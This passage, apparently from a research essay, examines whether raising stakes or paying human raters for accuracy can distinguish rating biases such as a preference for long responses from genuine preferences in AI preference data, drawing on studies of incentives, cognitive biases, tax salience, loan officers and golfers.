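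|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.6% | 19.8% | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| High | 55.0% | 14.2% | −0.8 | 1.0 |

The pull is 1.0 at both levels. The bias has halved, but the ratings don't show it because sensitivity has doubled.

The same four percentages also fit raters whose bias has not changed. If β and w stay at 1 at high stakes but the value gap doubles to −0.8, the log-odds are again −0.8 + 1 = 0.2 and −0.8 − 1 = −1.8. These raters are just as noisy as before and just as affected by length, but they now care twice as much about the other differences between A and B. Many other combinations also fit, such as β = 4, w = 0.25 and Δv = −0.2.

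Researchers often set β to 1 because they can't estimate it separately. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, warns that this doesn't mean β has no real value. Setting it to 1 at both levels of stakes would mean assuming that the value gap doubled.

Another approach is to look at relative weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which describes a way to personalise AI models, requires the weights on different rewards to add up to one. In our example, the pull of length is 2.5 times the value gap at low stakes and 1.25 times the gap at high stakes, so length matters half as much relative to the other differences between A and B. But this could be because raters give less weight to length or because they care more about those other differences.

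A developer who used only one version of the comparison could get even the direction of the change in bias wrong. When A has the padding, raters choose the longer response 64.6% of the time at low stakes and 55.0% at high stakes, so the bias seems to shrink. When B has the padding, the rates are 80.2% and 85.8%, so the bias seems to grow. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, criticises a related practice in economics. Researchers have compared outcomes at real and hypothetical stakes, which doesn't identify the biases that matter in most modern experiments. For ratings, a developer needs to compare the effect of padding at low and high stakes, and even that is not enough when β changes.

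In this example, Goldin and Reck's formula implies that −140% of the newly consistent raters prefer A. This impossible result is a warning that their assumptions don't hold here. Under those assumptions, higher stakes should make raters choose A less often when A has the padding and more often when B does, but here they choose A less often in both versions. Some raters who chose A despite B's padding at low stakes did so by accident, and these accidents become rarer at high stakes. Treating every choice against the padding as a real preference makes it look as if people who wanted A have disappeared.

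### Using comparisons with a known quality gap

A separate measure of β would help. Suppose raters also compare two responses of equal length, one with a factual error, and choose the correct one 73% of the time at low stakes. If β doubles and nothing else changes, they should choose it 88% of the time at high stakes. If β stays at 1 and only the value gap between A and B grows, the figure should stay at 73%. A result of 88% would suggest that β had doubled, and dividing the log-odds from the other high-stakes comparisons by two would recover Δv = −0.4 and w = 0.5.

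The developer has to know which response is better, but not by how much, because the size of the gap cancels out when we compare the two levels of stakes. Golden questions would not work well because their answers are too obvious. If raters choose correctly 98% of the time, doubling β raises this to 99.96%, and detecting such a small difference would take a lot of ratings. The developer needs questions that have a known answer but that raters often get wrong.

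This method also assumes that raters care equally about the error at both levels of stakes. If they care twice as much about errors when the stakes are high, they will choose the correct response 88% of the time even though β has not changed. Testing several kinds of known gap could help detect this. If raters choose the better response in three pairs 60%, 70% and 80% of the time at low stakes, doubling β should raise these figures to 69%, 84% and 94%. If raters have only become more concerned about facts, the figures for pairs that differ in tone should not change in the same way. But if every value gap grows by the same factor, this test cannot distinguish that from an increase in β.

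Finally, β has to change by the same factor in the test comparisons and the ordinary ones. Raters who earn accuracy pay may recognise the test comparisons and save their effort for those. Suppose β doubles in the test comparisons but rises only from 1 to 1.2 in the ordinary ones, and the pull of length in the ordinary ones stays at 1.0 in log-odds. The developer would conclude that w had fallen by half, when it had fallen by only a sixth.

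### What changing the stakes can add

A developer who only wants to know which response is better apart from its length can find out by swapping the padding, without changing the stakes. In the example, the average log-odds are negative at both levels of stakes, so the low-stakes ratings alone show that raters prefer B apart from length.

This assumes that padding helps both responses equally. If it adds 1.5 to A but only 0.5 to B, the low-stakes log-odds are 1.1 and −0.9. Their average is 0.1, so A wrongly appears better.

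Swapping the padding doesn't show whether a developer should correct for the effect of length. If raters favor length by mistake, B is the better response even when A is longer. If they favor it because they like detail, the padded A is worth 0.6 more to them than the unpadded B, and removing the effect would train the AI to write answers that people like less.

Changing the stakes can help only with this last question, and only if errors and tastes respond differently to the change. Even a perfect measure of w would not answer it, because either a bias or a value can shrink or persist when the stakes change.

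| What the pull of length is | What happens at high stakes | Example | Conclusion under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bias | It shrinks | A rater who judged by length starts checking the claims | Bias (correct) |
| A bias | It stays the same | A rater reads every line but still mistakes length for thoroughness | Value (wrong) |
| A value | It shrinks | A rater who usually likes detail wants a short answer about a child's high fever | Bias (wrong) |
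| A value | It stays the same | A rater wants detail however much depends on the answer | Value (correct) |

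## Biases that shrink when accuracy is paid

Paying for accuracy corrects a rater who judges by length only if the pay makes the rater try harder and the extra effort improves the judgment. People often try harder when paid for accuracy, but in many tasks their judgments get no better.

### Effort and skill

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people could earn by performing well. They compared judgment to factory production, with effort as the labour and a person's existing knowledge and methods as the capital. Pay can increase effort within seconds, but knowledge and methods take days or years to build, so they hardly change during an experiment.

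Paying people for correct answers can make them try harder and recall more. In one of the reviewed experiments, participants learned eight pairs of a digit and a noun, such as "3" and "frogs", and then earned either 1 cent or 5 cents for recalling the noun that went with a digit. They recalled 55% of the nouns for 5 cents and 18% for 1 cent, and their pupils widened more for the larger payment, which is a sign of mental effort. Another experiment tested memory for 28 checks that accountants look for in an audit. Participants who earned money for each correct item worked about three minutes longer than the others and recalled 12.0 checks instead of 9.8. But when they only had to recognise the checks on a list, pay barely raised the score, from 15.8 to 16.3, because extra time helps people search their memory but adds little when the items are in front of them.

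Extra effort also does little to improve accuracy when people are already doing nearly as well as they can, or don't know how to solve the problem. When participants had to repeat short strings of digits with a small change, higher pay widened their pupils, a sign of effort, but did not make them more accurate, because they got 88% right even at low pay. In a hard problem about bidding for a company, real money did not improve the bids, since few people can work out the best one. In an accounting task, paying $2.42 for each correct judgment cut the share of people making errors from 46% to 41%. Among those who scored high on a test of perceptual skill, the share fell from 44% to 21%.

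Trying harder can even make people less accurate. In one study, participants predicted which students had won honours based on their grades, and had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those paid 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to rely on their own judgment instead, and got 63% right.

The most common result across the 74 studies was no change in average performance. Where pay did help, the improvement usually came from paying something rather than nothing, and larger sums added little. Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which people violated a principle of rational choice at low stakes and followed it at high stakes. But they chose the studies informally and counted results instead of pooling them, so they could have missed small improvements.

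The same accuracy bonus can affect raters differently. A generalist who is offered the bonus for comparing two legal memos may read both to the end, but still pick the longer one if they can't tell which memo relies on an overturned case. An attorney who had been skimming could spend more time reading and find the mistake.

### Sorting errors by cause

In 1991 the psychologist Hal Arkes divided errors of judgment into three types by cause, which Yechiam (2024) explains in *Behavioral economics enhancers*, a review of attempts to improve judgment with money. *Psychophysically based* errors come from the way people translate quantities into feelings. For example, an extra $100 feels smaller when added to $5,000 than when added to $50. *Association-based* errors come from relying on whatever the question first brings to mind. *Strategy-based* errors come from applying a method that doesn't suit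 the problem.

Psychologists disagree about which of these errors Arkes thought pay could reduce. Yechiam reads him as saying that effort should help most with association-based errors, because people who try harder consider more possible answers. According to Ruscio (1998), paying for better judgments may not reduce these errors, and asking people to consider other scenarios may work better. Both readings could be right, because effort helps if people put it into looking for alternatives, but pay alone doesn't guarantee that they will. Arkes also warned that the search for a better answer may be biased.

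Length could influence raters who use it as a shortcut to save reading time, who associate long answers with expertise, or who score answers on a checklist that rewards every extra point. Paying for accuracy should weaken the shortcut. It would weaken the association with expertise only if raters began to wonder whether the short answer might be better, and it could make raters apply the checklist even more diligently.

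Studies of psychophysically based errors find little effect of pay. Yechiam cites experiments in which pay did not make people more patient about future rewards, stop them giving too much weight to small probabilities, or close the gap between what owners ask for an object and what buyers offer. But someone who prefers $50 today to $60 next month may be impatient rather than mistaken. Economists disagree about how much of this behaviour is error, and its persistence under pay doesn't show whether it is an error or a preference.

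### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

The cognitive reflection test is useful for finding biases that effort can correct, because its questions suggest a wrong answer that most people know enough arithmetic to reject. For example, if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes. The correct answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time.

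Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, pooled eight studies in which only some participants could earn money for correct answers. Among the 2,836 participants, this incentive raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant with the incentive did better than about 58% of those without it, compared with 50% if it had no effect.

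An earlier and much larger analysis found no effect of pay, but it compared studies that paid participants with other studies that didn't. When Yechiam and Zeif re-examined its data on 39,385 people and kept only studies whose incentives were money, paid participants scored higher, and larger payments were associated with higher scores.

The same two researchers also pooled 11 studies of the *conjunction fallacy*, with 3,276 participants. The best-known example describes Linda, who is outspoken, bright and concerned about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Pay again had a small effect (d = 0.19), multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 1.40. The average share of correct answers was 45% without pay and 55% with it. The size of the payment made no detectable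 difference, but Enke and colleagues used far larger sums when they tested other biases.

The improvement looked smaller in percentage points than in odds, which suggests that part of it came from studies where hardly anyone answered correctly. A rise from 2% to 3% correct multiplies the odds by about 1.5 but adds only one correct answer in 100.

These effects are smaller than those of pay on mental performance in general, for which Yechiam cites two meta-analyses with average effects of 0.34 and 0.60. They are also easy to miss. He calculates that a study with 100 participants has only a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and that an 80% chance would require about 390 people at each level of pay.

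The proposal would also misclassify most of the errors in the Linda problem as real preferences. Participants got the answer wrong 55% of the time without pay and 45% of the time with it. Under the proposal, the 10-point difference would count as bias and the remaining 45 points as a real preference. But those remaining answers are errors too, because a feminist bank teller can't be more likely than a bank teller, whatever a person's values.

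### Knowing which way to correct

Incentives seem to have a stronger effect on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number. Yechiam describes a meta-analysis by Li and colleagues of 56 studies in which people saw an arbitrary sum of money before pricing a product. The correlation between that sum and the price was 0.31 when the prices were hypothetical, 0.24 when one randomly chosen decision counted, and 0.16 when the incentives were certain. The incentive in such studies is that people may have to buy at the price they name. These correlations again come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

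Whether paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring may depend on who came up with the starting number. Someone trying to remember when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and adjust to a later year. Epley and Gilovich (2005) found that accuracy pay made people move further from their own starting numbers, but not from numbers supplied by an experimenter.

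Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) offered a different explanation. People who start from 1776 know that the answer is later, but people who have just considered whether a river is longer or shorter than 2,000 km may not know whether to adjust up or down. Paying for accuracy also moved participants further from supplied numbers when they knew the right direction, but when they didn't, extra effort could move their estimates either way.

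Knowing the direction of a bias is part of what Camerer and Hogarth call capital. A rater who has learned that long answers tend to look better than they are knows which way to correct a first impression, while one who has never suspected this may reread both answers and become more confident in the same mistake. A developer could warn raters about length, but raters paid for accuracy would then also learn which answer the developer is likely to score as correct.

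### When pay changes what people report

In political surveys, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, and each side's answers favour its own party. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran two experiments to find out whether people believed their own answers. In the first, according to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), some participants entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chances of winning. The gap between the parties' answers shrank sharply. The researchers also paid for the answer "don't know", and concluded that people often recognise their own ignorance. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found that paying for correct answers also narrowed partisan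 differences in what people reported about the economy.

Extra effort is probably not the main reason these biases shrink. Bullock and colleagues suggest that much of the partisan gap is cheerleading, in which people use a survey to support their party and stop when it costs them money. Camerer and Hogarth describe a similar change when people guess which of two lights will come on next. If the red light comes on 60% of the time, guessing red every time wins most often, but many people guess green now and then, perhaps to relieve the boredom. Higher pay makes them choose red more often. If so, they are giving up a small pleasure for money rather than thinking more clearly.

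Accuracy pay may also lead people to give the answer they expect to be marked correct, even if they don't believe it. Suppose a voter sincerely believes that the official unemployment figures are false. If the researchers score answers against those figures, the voter earns more by repeating them. Paying for "don't know" doesn't rule this problem out, because a voter who expects to be marked wrong may take the small certain payment instead of stating their belief. In both cases the gap between the parties' answers shrinks, although the voter's belief has not changed.

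A later experiment suggests that much of the disagreement is sincere. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes how participants chose one of five articles to read, which came from a left-leaning source, a right-leaning source, an expert source and two mainstream sources. They then marked political statements as true or false and said how sure they were. A random group had a financial incentive to be correct. The researchers still found a substantial partisan divide. This is compatible with the earlier results, since some people may be cheerleading while others believe what they say.

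Raters whose bonus depends on matching a panel of experts are in the same position as the voter. If they start choosing shorter answers, they may have noticed that the longer ones were padded, or they may have guessed that the panel likes brevity. In the second case, a rater who values detail would hide that preference, and anyone using the proposal would mistake it for a bias.

### Tripling a sales tax

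*Attention Variation and Welfare* (Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, 2018) comes closer to what the proposal needs. It raises the stakes of a decision and measures how much a particular mistake shrinks, without scoring anyone's answers. American shops add sales tax at the till, so shoppers tend to overlook it when they read the price tag. The paper tests whether they overlook less of the tax when it is larger.

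The 2,998 shoppers in the final sample twice named the highest tag price they would pay for each of 20 household products. In the first round, one group paid no tax, another paid the ordinary rate in their city, and a third paid three times that rate. In the second round, nobody paid tax. About a quarter of the participants received $20 to spend, and a computer picked one of their decisions and drew a random price. If that price was no higher than the one they had named, they bought the product at the random price, plus any tax, and received it by post. Their answers could therefore determine what they bought with the money, and they did best by naming their true limit.

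Because each shopper also priced the products without tax, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones could calculate how much weight the shopper gave the tax. A weight of 1 means the shopper counted all of it, and 0 means the shopper ignored it. The average weight was about 0.25 at the ordinary rate and 0.48 at the triple rate.

In money, the change looks different. The ordinary rate averaged about 7.3%. The last column shows how much too high the named price would be for a shopper with the average weight who would pay $10 for a product without tax:

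| Tax rate | Correct tag price | Price at the average weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | $9.32 | $9.82 | $0.50 |
| 21.9% | $8.20 | $9.05 | $0.85 |

Shoppers ignored 75% of a tax, but only 52% when it was tripled. Their error in dollars still grew, because tripling the tax raised both the stakes and the amount there was to ignore. Paying raters for accuracy avoids this problem, since a bonus raises the stakes without making the responses longer. Raising the stakes by asking about serious illness might not avoid it, because those questions may also get longer answers.

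Shoppers also gave the tax more weight on products that they valued at $5 or more than on cheaper ones. This held when Taubinsky and Rees-Jones compared decisions by the same person, so the difference did not arise simply because attentive people liked expensive things. They warn that the unusual triple tax may have surprised shoppers and led them to give it more attention than they would in the long run, or that shoppers may have needed more time to change their habits. People in the triple-tax group were also more likely to fail a question about which tax applied. The main analysis excluded those who failed, but the result held in checks that allowed for this. Other experiments on whether larger taxes get more attention have had mixed results.

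Even tripling the tax fell far short of removing the neglect. If the average weight kept rising linearly, it would reach 1 only at nearly eight times the ordinary rate, a tax of about 56%. The averages also don't show how many people made the mistake. A weight of 0.48 could mean that every shopper counted about half the tax, or that about half the shoppers counted all of it and the rest counted none.

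In the group that never paid tax, prices fell by an average of 42 cents between the first round and the second, although nothing about the tax had changed. That is more than twice the 18 cents by which the ordinary tax lowered the typical shopper's price for a $10 product. Without this group, the researchers would have mistaken the drift for part of the response to tax. Raters who judge the same pairs at low and then high stakes may drift too, so some raters should judge the pairs twice at the same stakes.

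The experiment also assumes that the correct weight for tax is known. A dollar of tax costs the shopper as much as a dollar on the price tag, so the correct weight is 1, and a shopper who gives tax less weight is making a mistake. We can't make a similar assumption about length, because nobody knows how much weight a rater should give to 100 extra words.

### Loan officers who alternate

People who have just seen a coin land heads twice often expect tails, although heads and tails are still equally likely. This is the *gambler's fallacy*. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for its effects among professionals who judge one case after another. Someone who has just approved an application may expect the next one to be bad and reject it for that reason.

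Their evidence on pay comes from an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper with Indian bank loan officers, who averaged ten years' experience. In each session, an officer approved or rejected six real applications that banks had already processed, so the researchers knew which loans had gone well. Because the files came in random order, the previous file, which is a frame in Goldin and Reck's terms, had no bearing on the quality of the next. Any link between consecutive decisions therefore counts as a mistake, regardless of pay.

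Each session used one of three pay schemes, chosen at random. The table gives the payments in rupees and how much less likely moderate officers were to approve a file after approving the previous one. Moderate officers are those who approved between 30% and 70% of files in their other sessions.

| Scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Reject | Drop in approvals after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
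| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 | 23 points |
| Stronger | 20 | 0 | 10 | 5 points |
| Strongest | 50 | −100 | 0 | 5 points |

Among all officers, the drop was 8 points under flat pay and near zero under the other two schemes. Officers who approved nearly everything had little chance to alternate, which helps explain the smaller figure. Chen and colleagues estimate that the order of the files reversed 9% of moderate officers' decisions under flat pay. Adjusting for the true quality of each loan made little difference.

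The schemes changed the incentive to approve loans as well as the reward for accuracy. The officers knew that about two-thirds of the loans were good. At those odds, approving a file without reading it earned 20 rupees more than rejecting it under flat pay, 3.3 rupees more under the stronger scheme, and nothing extra under the strongest. Officers under flat pay therefore had a financial reason to approve everything. Those who still rejected files may have done so for their reputation, since each officer received a record of their accuracy that their bank might see. A cleaner comparison for raters would reward a correct choice equally whichever response it favoured, and change only the size of the reward.

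Chen and colleagues considered other explanations for the alternation. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who noticed this pattern would have been right to expect a bad loan after several good ones. But higher pay for accuracy should have made officers use the pattern more, and instead they alternated less. Quotas and fairness to applicants are also unlikely explanations, because the decisions affected no real loans. The researchers could not fully rule out a contrast effect, in which an average file looks worse after a good one.

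Officers also alternated less when they spent longer on a file and when they had more education or experience, which is consistent with effort and skill reducing the bias. But reading times were not randomly assigned, so the officers who read longer may already have been better judges.

Officers who alternate less may still believe in the gambler's fallacy. Chen and colleagues point out that they may expect a bad file just as strongly as before but read it carefully enough for the evidence to outweigh the expectation. In the formula for raters' choices, the pull b would stay the same while its weight w fell. If so, the bias should return when the evidence is hard to read. Baseball umpires show this pattern. They are less likely to call a pitch a strike if they called the previous one a strike, and the effect is 10 to 15 times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious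 ones. A rater on accuracy pay might ignore length when one response contains a plain error, but favour the longer response again when the two are close in quality.

A serious outcome does not remove the bias either. Chen and colleagues also studied US asylum judges, whose decisions determine whether applicants face deportation. In some groups of cases, judges were 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. The decisions mattered greatly to the applicants, but the judges earned nothing extra for getting them right.

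## Biases that persist at very high pay

Most experiments that pay for accuracy offer small sums, so a bias that persists in them might still disappear when people have a lot to gain. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* by offering students more than a month's income for a correct answer.

### A month's income for a right answer

The researchers worked in Nairobi, where their budget bought more than it would have in the US or Europe. They recruited 1,236 students and offered some a standard bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) for a correct answer, and others 13,000 shillings ($130). The median student earned about $120 a month. Adjusted for local prices, the two bonuses were worth about $23.50 and $2,350 in the US.

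Each student first answered two questions on one bias, with no bonus and no hint that one would follow. The student then answered two questions on a different bias for either the standard or the high bonus, and a computer picked which of the two answers counted for payment. Only the size of the bonus was randomized. The unpaid questions always came first, so practice or fatigue could also explain a difference between unpaid and paid answers.

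Enke and colleagues chose four biases that produce objectively wrong answers. One was *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to ignore how common something is. In one example, 1% of 40-year-old women who go for screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive mammogram to have cancer?

Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer, or 7.8%. People who ignore the base rate answer 80%. Students answered one problem of this kind in percentages and another in counts of people, with a diagram.

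Another task tested reasoning about rules. A friend says that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other, and four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. Checking this requires turning over the 8 and the brown card, since only a card that is both even and brown would break the rule, but many people turn over the green one. Students also saw a more familiar version, in which they had to enforce the drinking age in a bar and the cards showed a beer, a soda, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old.

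The other two biases were anchoring and the intuitive errors in the cognitive reflection test. This table leaves out anchoring because it has no simple score. The fourth column shows the largest improvement compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

| Task | Correct at standard pay | Change at high pay (points) | Largest plausible gain (points) | Extra time at high pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 38% | +9.9 | 18 | 35% |
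| Base rates, in percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 4 | 47% |
| Base rates, in counts | 25% | +7.5 | 18 | 52% |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 3 | 30% |
| Card rule, in a bar | 59% | +2.8 | 14 | 28% |

Across all the tasks, students with the high bonus took 39% longer to answer, so they evidently believed the bonus was real and tried harder. They still got about 40% to 90% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The only statistically significant improvement was in cognitive reflection, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

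In the anchoring task, students saw a number near 20 or near 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number. They said whether a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and then estimated the quantity. Raising the number by 10 raised the average estimate by 4.9 at standard pay and by 5.1 at high pay. This result is less precise than the others, and high pay could have weakened this effect by up to about a third without the study detecting it.

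Economists expected bonuses to improve performance more than they did. Before publishing, Enke and colleagues showed the unpaid results to 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students who knew the field, and asked them to predict the results with standard and high bonuses. On average, they predicted that performance would improve by about 25% from no bonus to the standard bonus, and by another 25% from the standard bonus to the high one. More than half of the predictions fell outside the margin of error around the true result, and nine in ten of those were too optimistic.

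### Missing skill or missing effort

Enke and colleagues think the students mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problems, and that trying harder rarely helps people find it. Among students on the same pay, those who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Scores on the cognitive reflection questions may have improved because the tempting answers are easy to disprove. One question says that a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and that the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Anyone who answers that the ball costs 10 can add up the prices and get 120. A student who thinks the woman's risk of cancer is 80% has no such quick check.

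Changing how a problem was presented made much more difference than multiplying the bonus by 100. Across all levels of pay, students got 11% of the base-rate problems right when the numbers were given as percentages and 26% when they were given as counts. They got the card problem right 14% of the time in its abstract version and 57% of the time in the version set in a bar.

But the high bonus led students to spend only 72 seconds longer on the average question, even though a month's income was at stake. They may have stopped because they thought they had finished. They rated their confidence in their answers to the card problems at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, and their confidence hardly changed with pay. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer sees no reason to check it, however large the bonus. Enke and colleagues acknowledge that either overconfidence or a lack of skill could explain the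 results. The two may go together, since people who can't solve a problem often can't see that they have failed.

The study also tested only how money affects people working alone for a few minutes. Each student answered two questions per bias in a single sitting, and could not practise, learn from mistakes or take advice. Someone facing a real decision worth a month's income might ask a friend who knows statistics. Raters who compare responses for months could also learn from feedback, and a bonus might give them a reason to do so. Over months, accuracy pay could therefore reduce biases that it does not reduce within an hour.

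### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose someone can have either a 90% chance of winning $4 or a 10% chance of winning $40. In cases like this, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when they price each separately. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. Either answer could be reasonable alone, but they can't both show which bet the person prefers.

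The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic reported such reversals in 1971. Their first experiment used hypothetical bets. According to *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013), its participants chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 441 of 1,038 comparisons. They did the opposite in only 32.

Preference reversals continued even when participants could receive what a bet paid. Economists had suspected that people were careless because little or nothing depended on their answers. To test this, Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments that they "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". In one of the paid experiments, 91 of 262 comparisons (35%) were inconsistent.

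Collins and James (2015) explain that researchers usually compare an either/or choice with a selling procedure, in which the participant states the lowest price they would accept for a bet. The researcher then draws a random offer, and the participant sells at the offered price if it is at least as high as the stated one. Participants gain nothing by exaggerating, because the price they state affects only whether they sell, not how much they receive. But participants who misunderstand this could appear to have inconsistent preferences.

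Later analysts disagreed about how much payment had changed people's behavior. When Berg and colleagues pooled the experiments, people reversed in 40.9% of comparisons without payment and 36.2% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, argue that payment led to an improvement that these overall rates don't show. Their model assumes that everyone has a stable preference for one of the bets but sometimes reports the wrong one, with different error rates for choosing and pricing. No combination of preferences and error rates in the model can produce the pattern in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, but the model generally fits results from experiments with payment. For Grether and Plott's paid experiment, it implies that 12% of participants preferred the safer bet, and that people reported the wrong preference 32%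 of the time when choosing and 8% of the time when pricing.

If this is right, the reversals that persist when participants are paid are noise rather than bias. But the fit is weak evidence, because the model has three adjustable numbers and the data contain only three independent frequencies, so the model fits perfectly whenever those numbers come out between 0% and 100%. The same data fit an account in which 88% of participants preferred the safer bet and reported the wrong preference 68% of the time when choosing and 92% of the time when pricing. We reject that account only because we assume that people are usually right about what they want, which is the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward.

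Payment may not have been necessary for the improvement. Berg and colleagues ran new experiments in which they played out the bets but paid nothing for the results, and this was enough for the model to fit. They suggest that seeing the outcomes let participants keep score. Practice seems to help too. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had participants bid for bets in an auction with immediate feedback. Reversals appeared in the first round whether or not money was at stake. By the fifth round, bids generally agreed with choices, and reversals were no longer more common in one direction. Five rounds of pricing the bets individually did not have the same result.

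Reversals are a problem for the proposal to treat high-stakes judgments as a guide to values. A rater might choose response A over response B but score B higher when rating them separately. If both judgments stay the same at high stakes, the proposal implies that the rater really prefers A to B and also B to A.

### Slower responses, same bias

In Nairobi, the main sign that students were trying harder was that they took longer to respond. But slower judgments need not be better, as *Pavlovian biases* show. People find it easier to act when they might win something and to hold back when they might lose something, even when the situation calls for the reverse.

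Algermissen and den Ouden (2023), in *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, measured this tendency in 55 people and analysed the results of 54. Participants saw pictures of gems and learned by trial and error whether to press a button for each one. They could win points with some gems and lose points with others. For half of the gems of each kind, the right response went against the automatic tendency, so participants had to hold back from pressing to win points or press to avoid losing them. On a random half of the 320 trials, a red circle around the gem meant five times as many points were at stake.

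The researchers thought higher stakes might strengthen the tendency, since automatic reactions matter most in emergencies, and freezing makes more sense in front of a lion than a small spider. They also thought higher stakes might weaken it by making people put more effort into controlling it. Participants were just as biased in what they did when more points were at stake, though they took longer to respond, especially when the right response went against the tendency.

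People who slow down to be accurate usually wait until they have more evidence. Algermissen and den Ouden's model of the response times suggests that these participants did not, and that the extra time came before or after the decision itself. Algermissen and den Ouden speculate that people tried ineffectively to control the tendency, or that the prospect of a large reward briefly stopped them from moving, as it does in rodents. The study was small, and its stakes were points multiplied by five, which is very different from a month's income. But participants had hundreds of trials with feedback, so lack of practice doesn't explain the result. If raters spend longer on high-stakes comparisons, a developer therefore can't assume that they are judging them better.

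### Golfers putting for par

Professionals have practice and a strong reason to get things right. In golf, *par* is the number of strokes a professional typically needs for a hole. A *birdie* is one stroke under par, and a *bogey* is one over. Only the total over 72 holes determines the winner, so a stroke saved on a birdie putt is worth as much as one saved on a par putt.

Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse*, examined more than 2.5 million putts by 421 golfers on the PGA Tour, the main professional circuit in the US. From the same distance, golfers made birdie putts about 2 percentage points less often than other putts. In 2,828 pairs of putts that started within an inch of each other on the same hole on the same day, golfers made 88.0% of the par putts and 83.5% of the birdie putts. Pope and Schweitzer favour *loss aversion* as the explanation, meaning the tendency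 to mind a loss more than an equal missed gain. In their account, golfers concentrate harder on par putts because missing one loses a stroke against par.

Learning also explains part of the gap, because a par putt is more often the golfer's second putt on the green, and the first one shows how the ball rolls. The gap shrank by 20 to 30% when Pope and Schweitzer allowed for this. When they looked only at putts that followed a long approach shot, which gives golfers less chance to learn about the green, the gap was under 1 point, though still statistically significant.

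Even a small gap in accuracy between birdie and par putts costs golfers a lot of money. Pope and Schweitzer estimate that making birdie putts as accurately as par putts would save a golfer more than one stroke per tournament. One stroke fewer in every tournament would have earned the top 20 golfers in 2007 an average of $640,000 more each that year. They might not have been able to earn this money, because a golfer may not be able to concentrate fully on every putt. The gap was as large among higher-ranked golfers as among lower-ranked ones.

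This is good evidence that a bias can survive alongside large rewards, but it can't show how the rewards affected the bias. Every putt in the data came from a professional tournament, and nobody measured the same golfers on the same greens with nothing to win. The gap might have been much larger or smaller without the money.

The gap did narrow during tournaments, from 3.8 points in the first round to 2.1 in the fourth. But a stroke counts the same towards the total in every round, so the final round shouldn't be treated as the high-stakes condition. Pope and Schweitzer attribute the narrowing to golfers beginning to compare themselves with their rivals instead of with par.

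Whether the gap is a mistake depends on what golfers want. Woods said in 2007 that making big par putts felt more important than making birdie putts, because a player never wants to drop a shot. If golfers care only about prize money and winning, this attitude works against them. But a golfer might take enough pride in a round without bogeys to give up some money for it, in which case part of the gap reflects a real preference. Putting data alone can't show which is true, however much money is at stake.

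### How far the two sides disagree

In Yechiam and Zeif's meta-analyses, accuracy pay improved answers by about 0.2 standard deviations, both in cognitive reflection and in the Linda problem. The Nairobi study could plausibly have missed gains of this size in the base-rate problem stated in counts and in the bar problem, where its data are consistent with improvements as large as 18 and 14 points. It is less likely to have missed them in the two abstract tasks, where improvements above 3 or 4 points are unlikely.

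The two sets of results mostly measure different effects. The meta-analyses compare some pay with none, while the randomized comparison in Nairobi is between a normal bonus and a very large one. When Enke and colleagues pooled every task except anchoring, unpaid students scored 3.4 points lower than those on the standard bonus. This gap could be due to the order of the questions, but it also fits Camerer and Hogarth's finding that paying something matters more than paying a lot.

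In *Experimental methods*, Gneezy (2026) takes a similar position, even though he co-wrote the Nairobi study. He accepts that incentives sometimes increase effort and reduce noise, but says this depends on the context. Complicated payment rules can confuse people so much that simple unpaid questions work better, and very high stakes can make people perform worse under the pressure.

Both sides can therefore accept that pay helps somewhat when people can find the right answer, and that many errors remain even then. They disagree about how large and how common the gains are. Even a real gain of this size is too small for the proposal to work, as the results on the Linda problem showed.

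### Why persistence does not show a value

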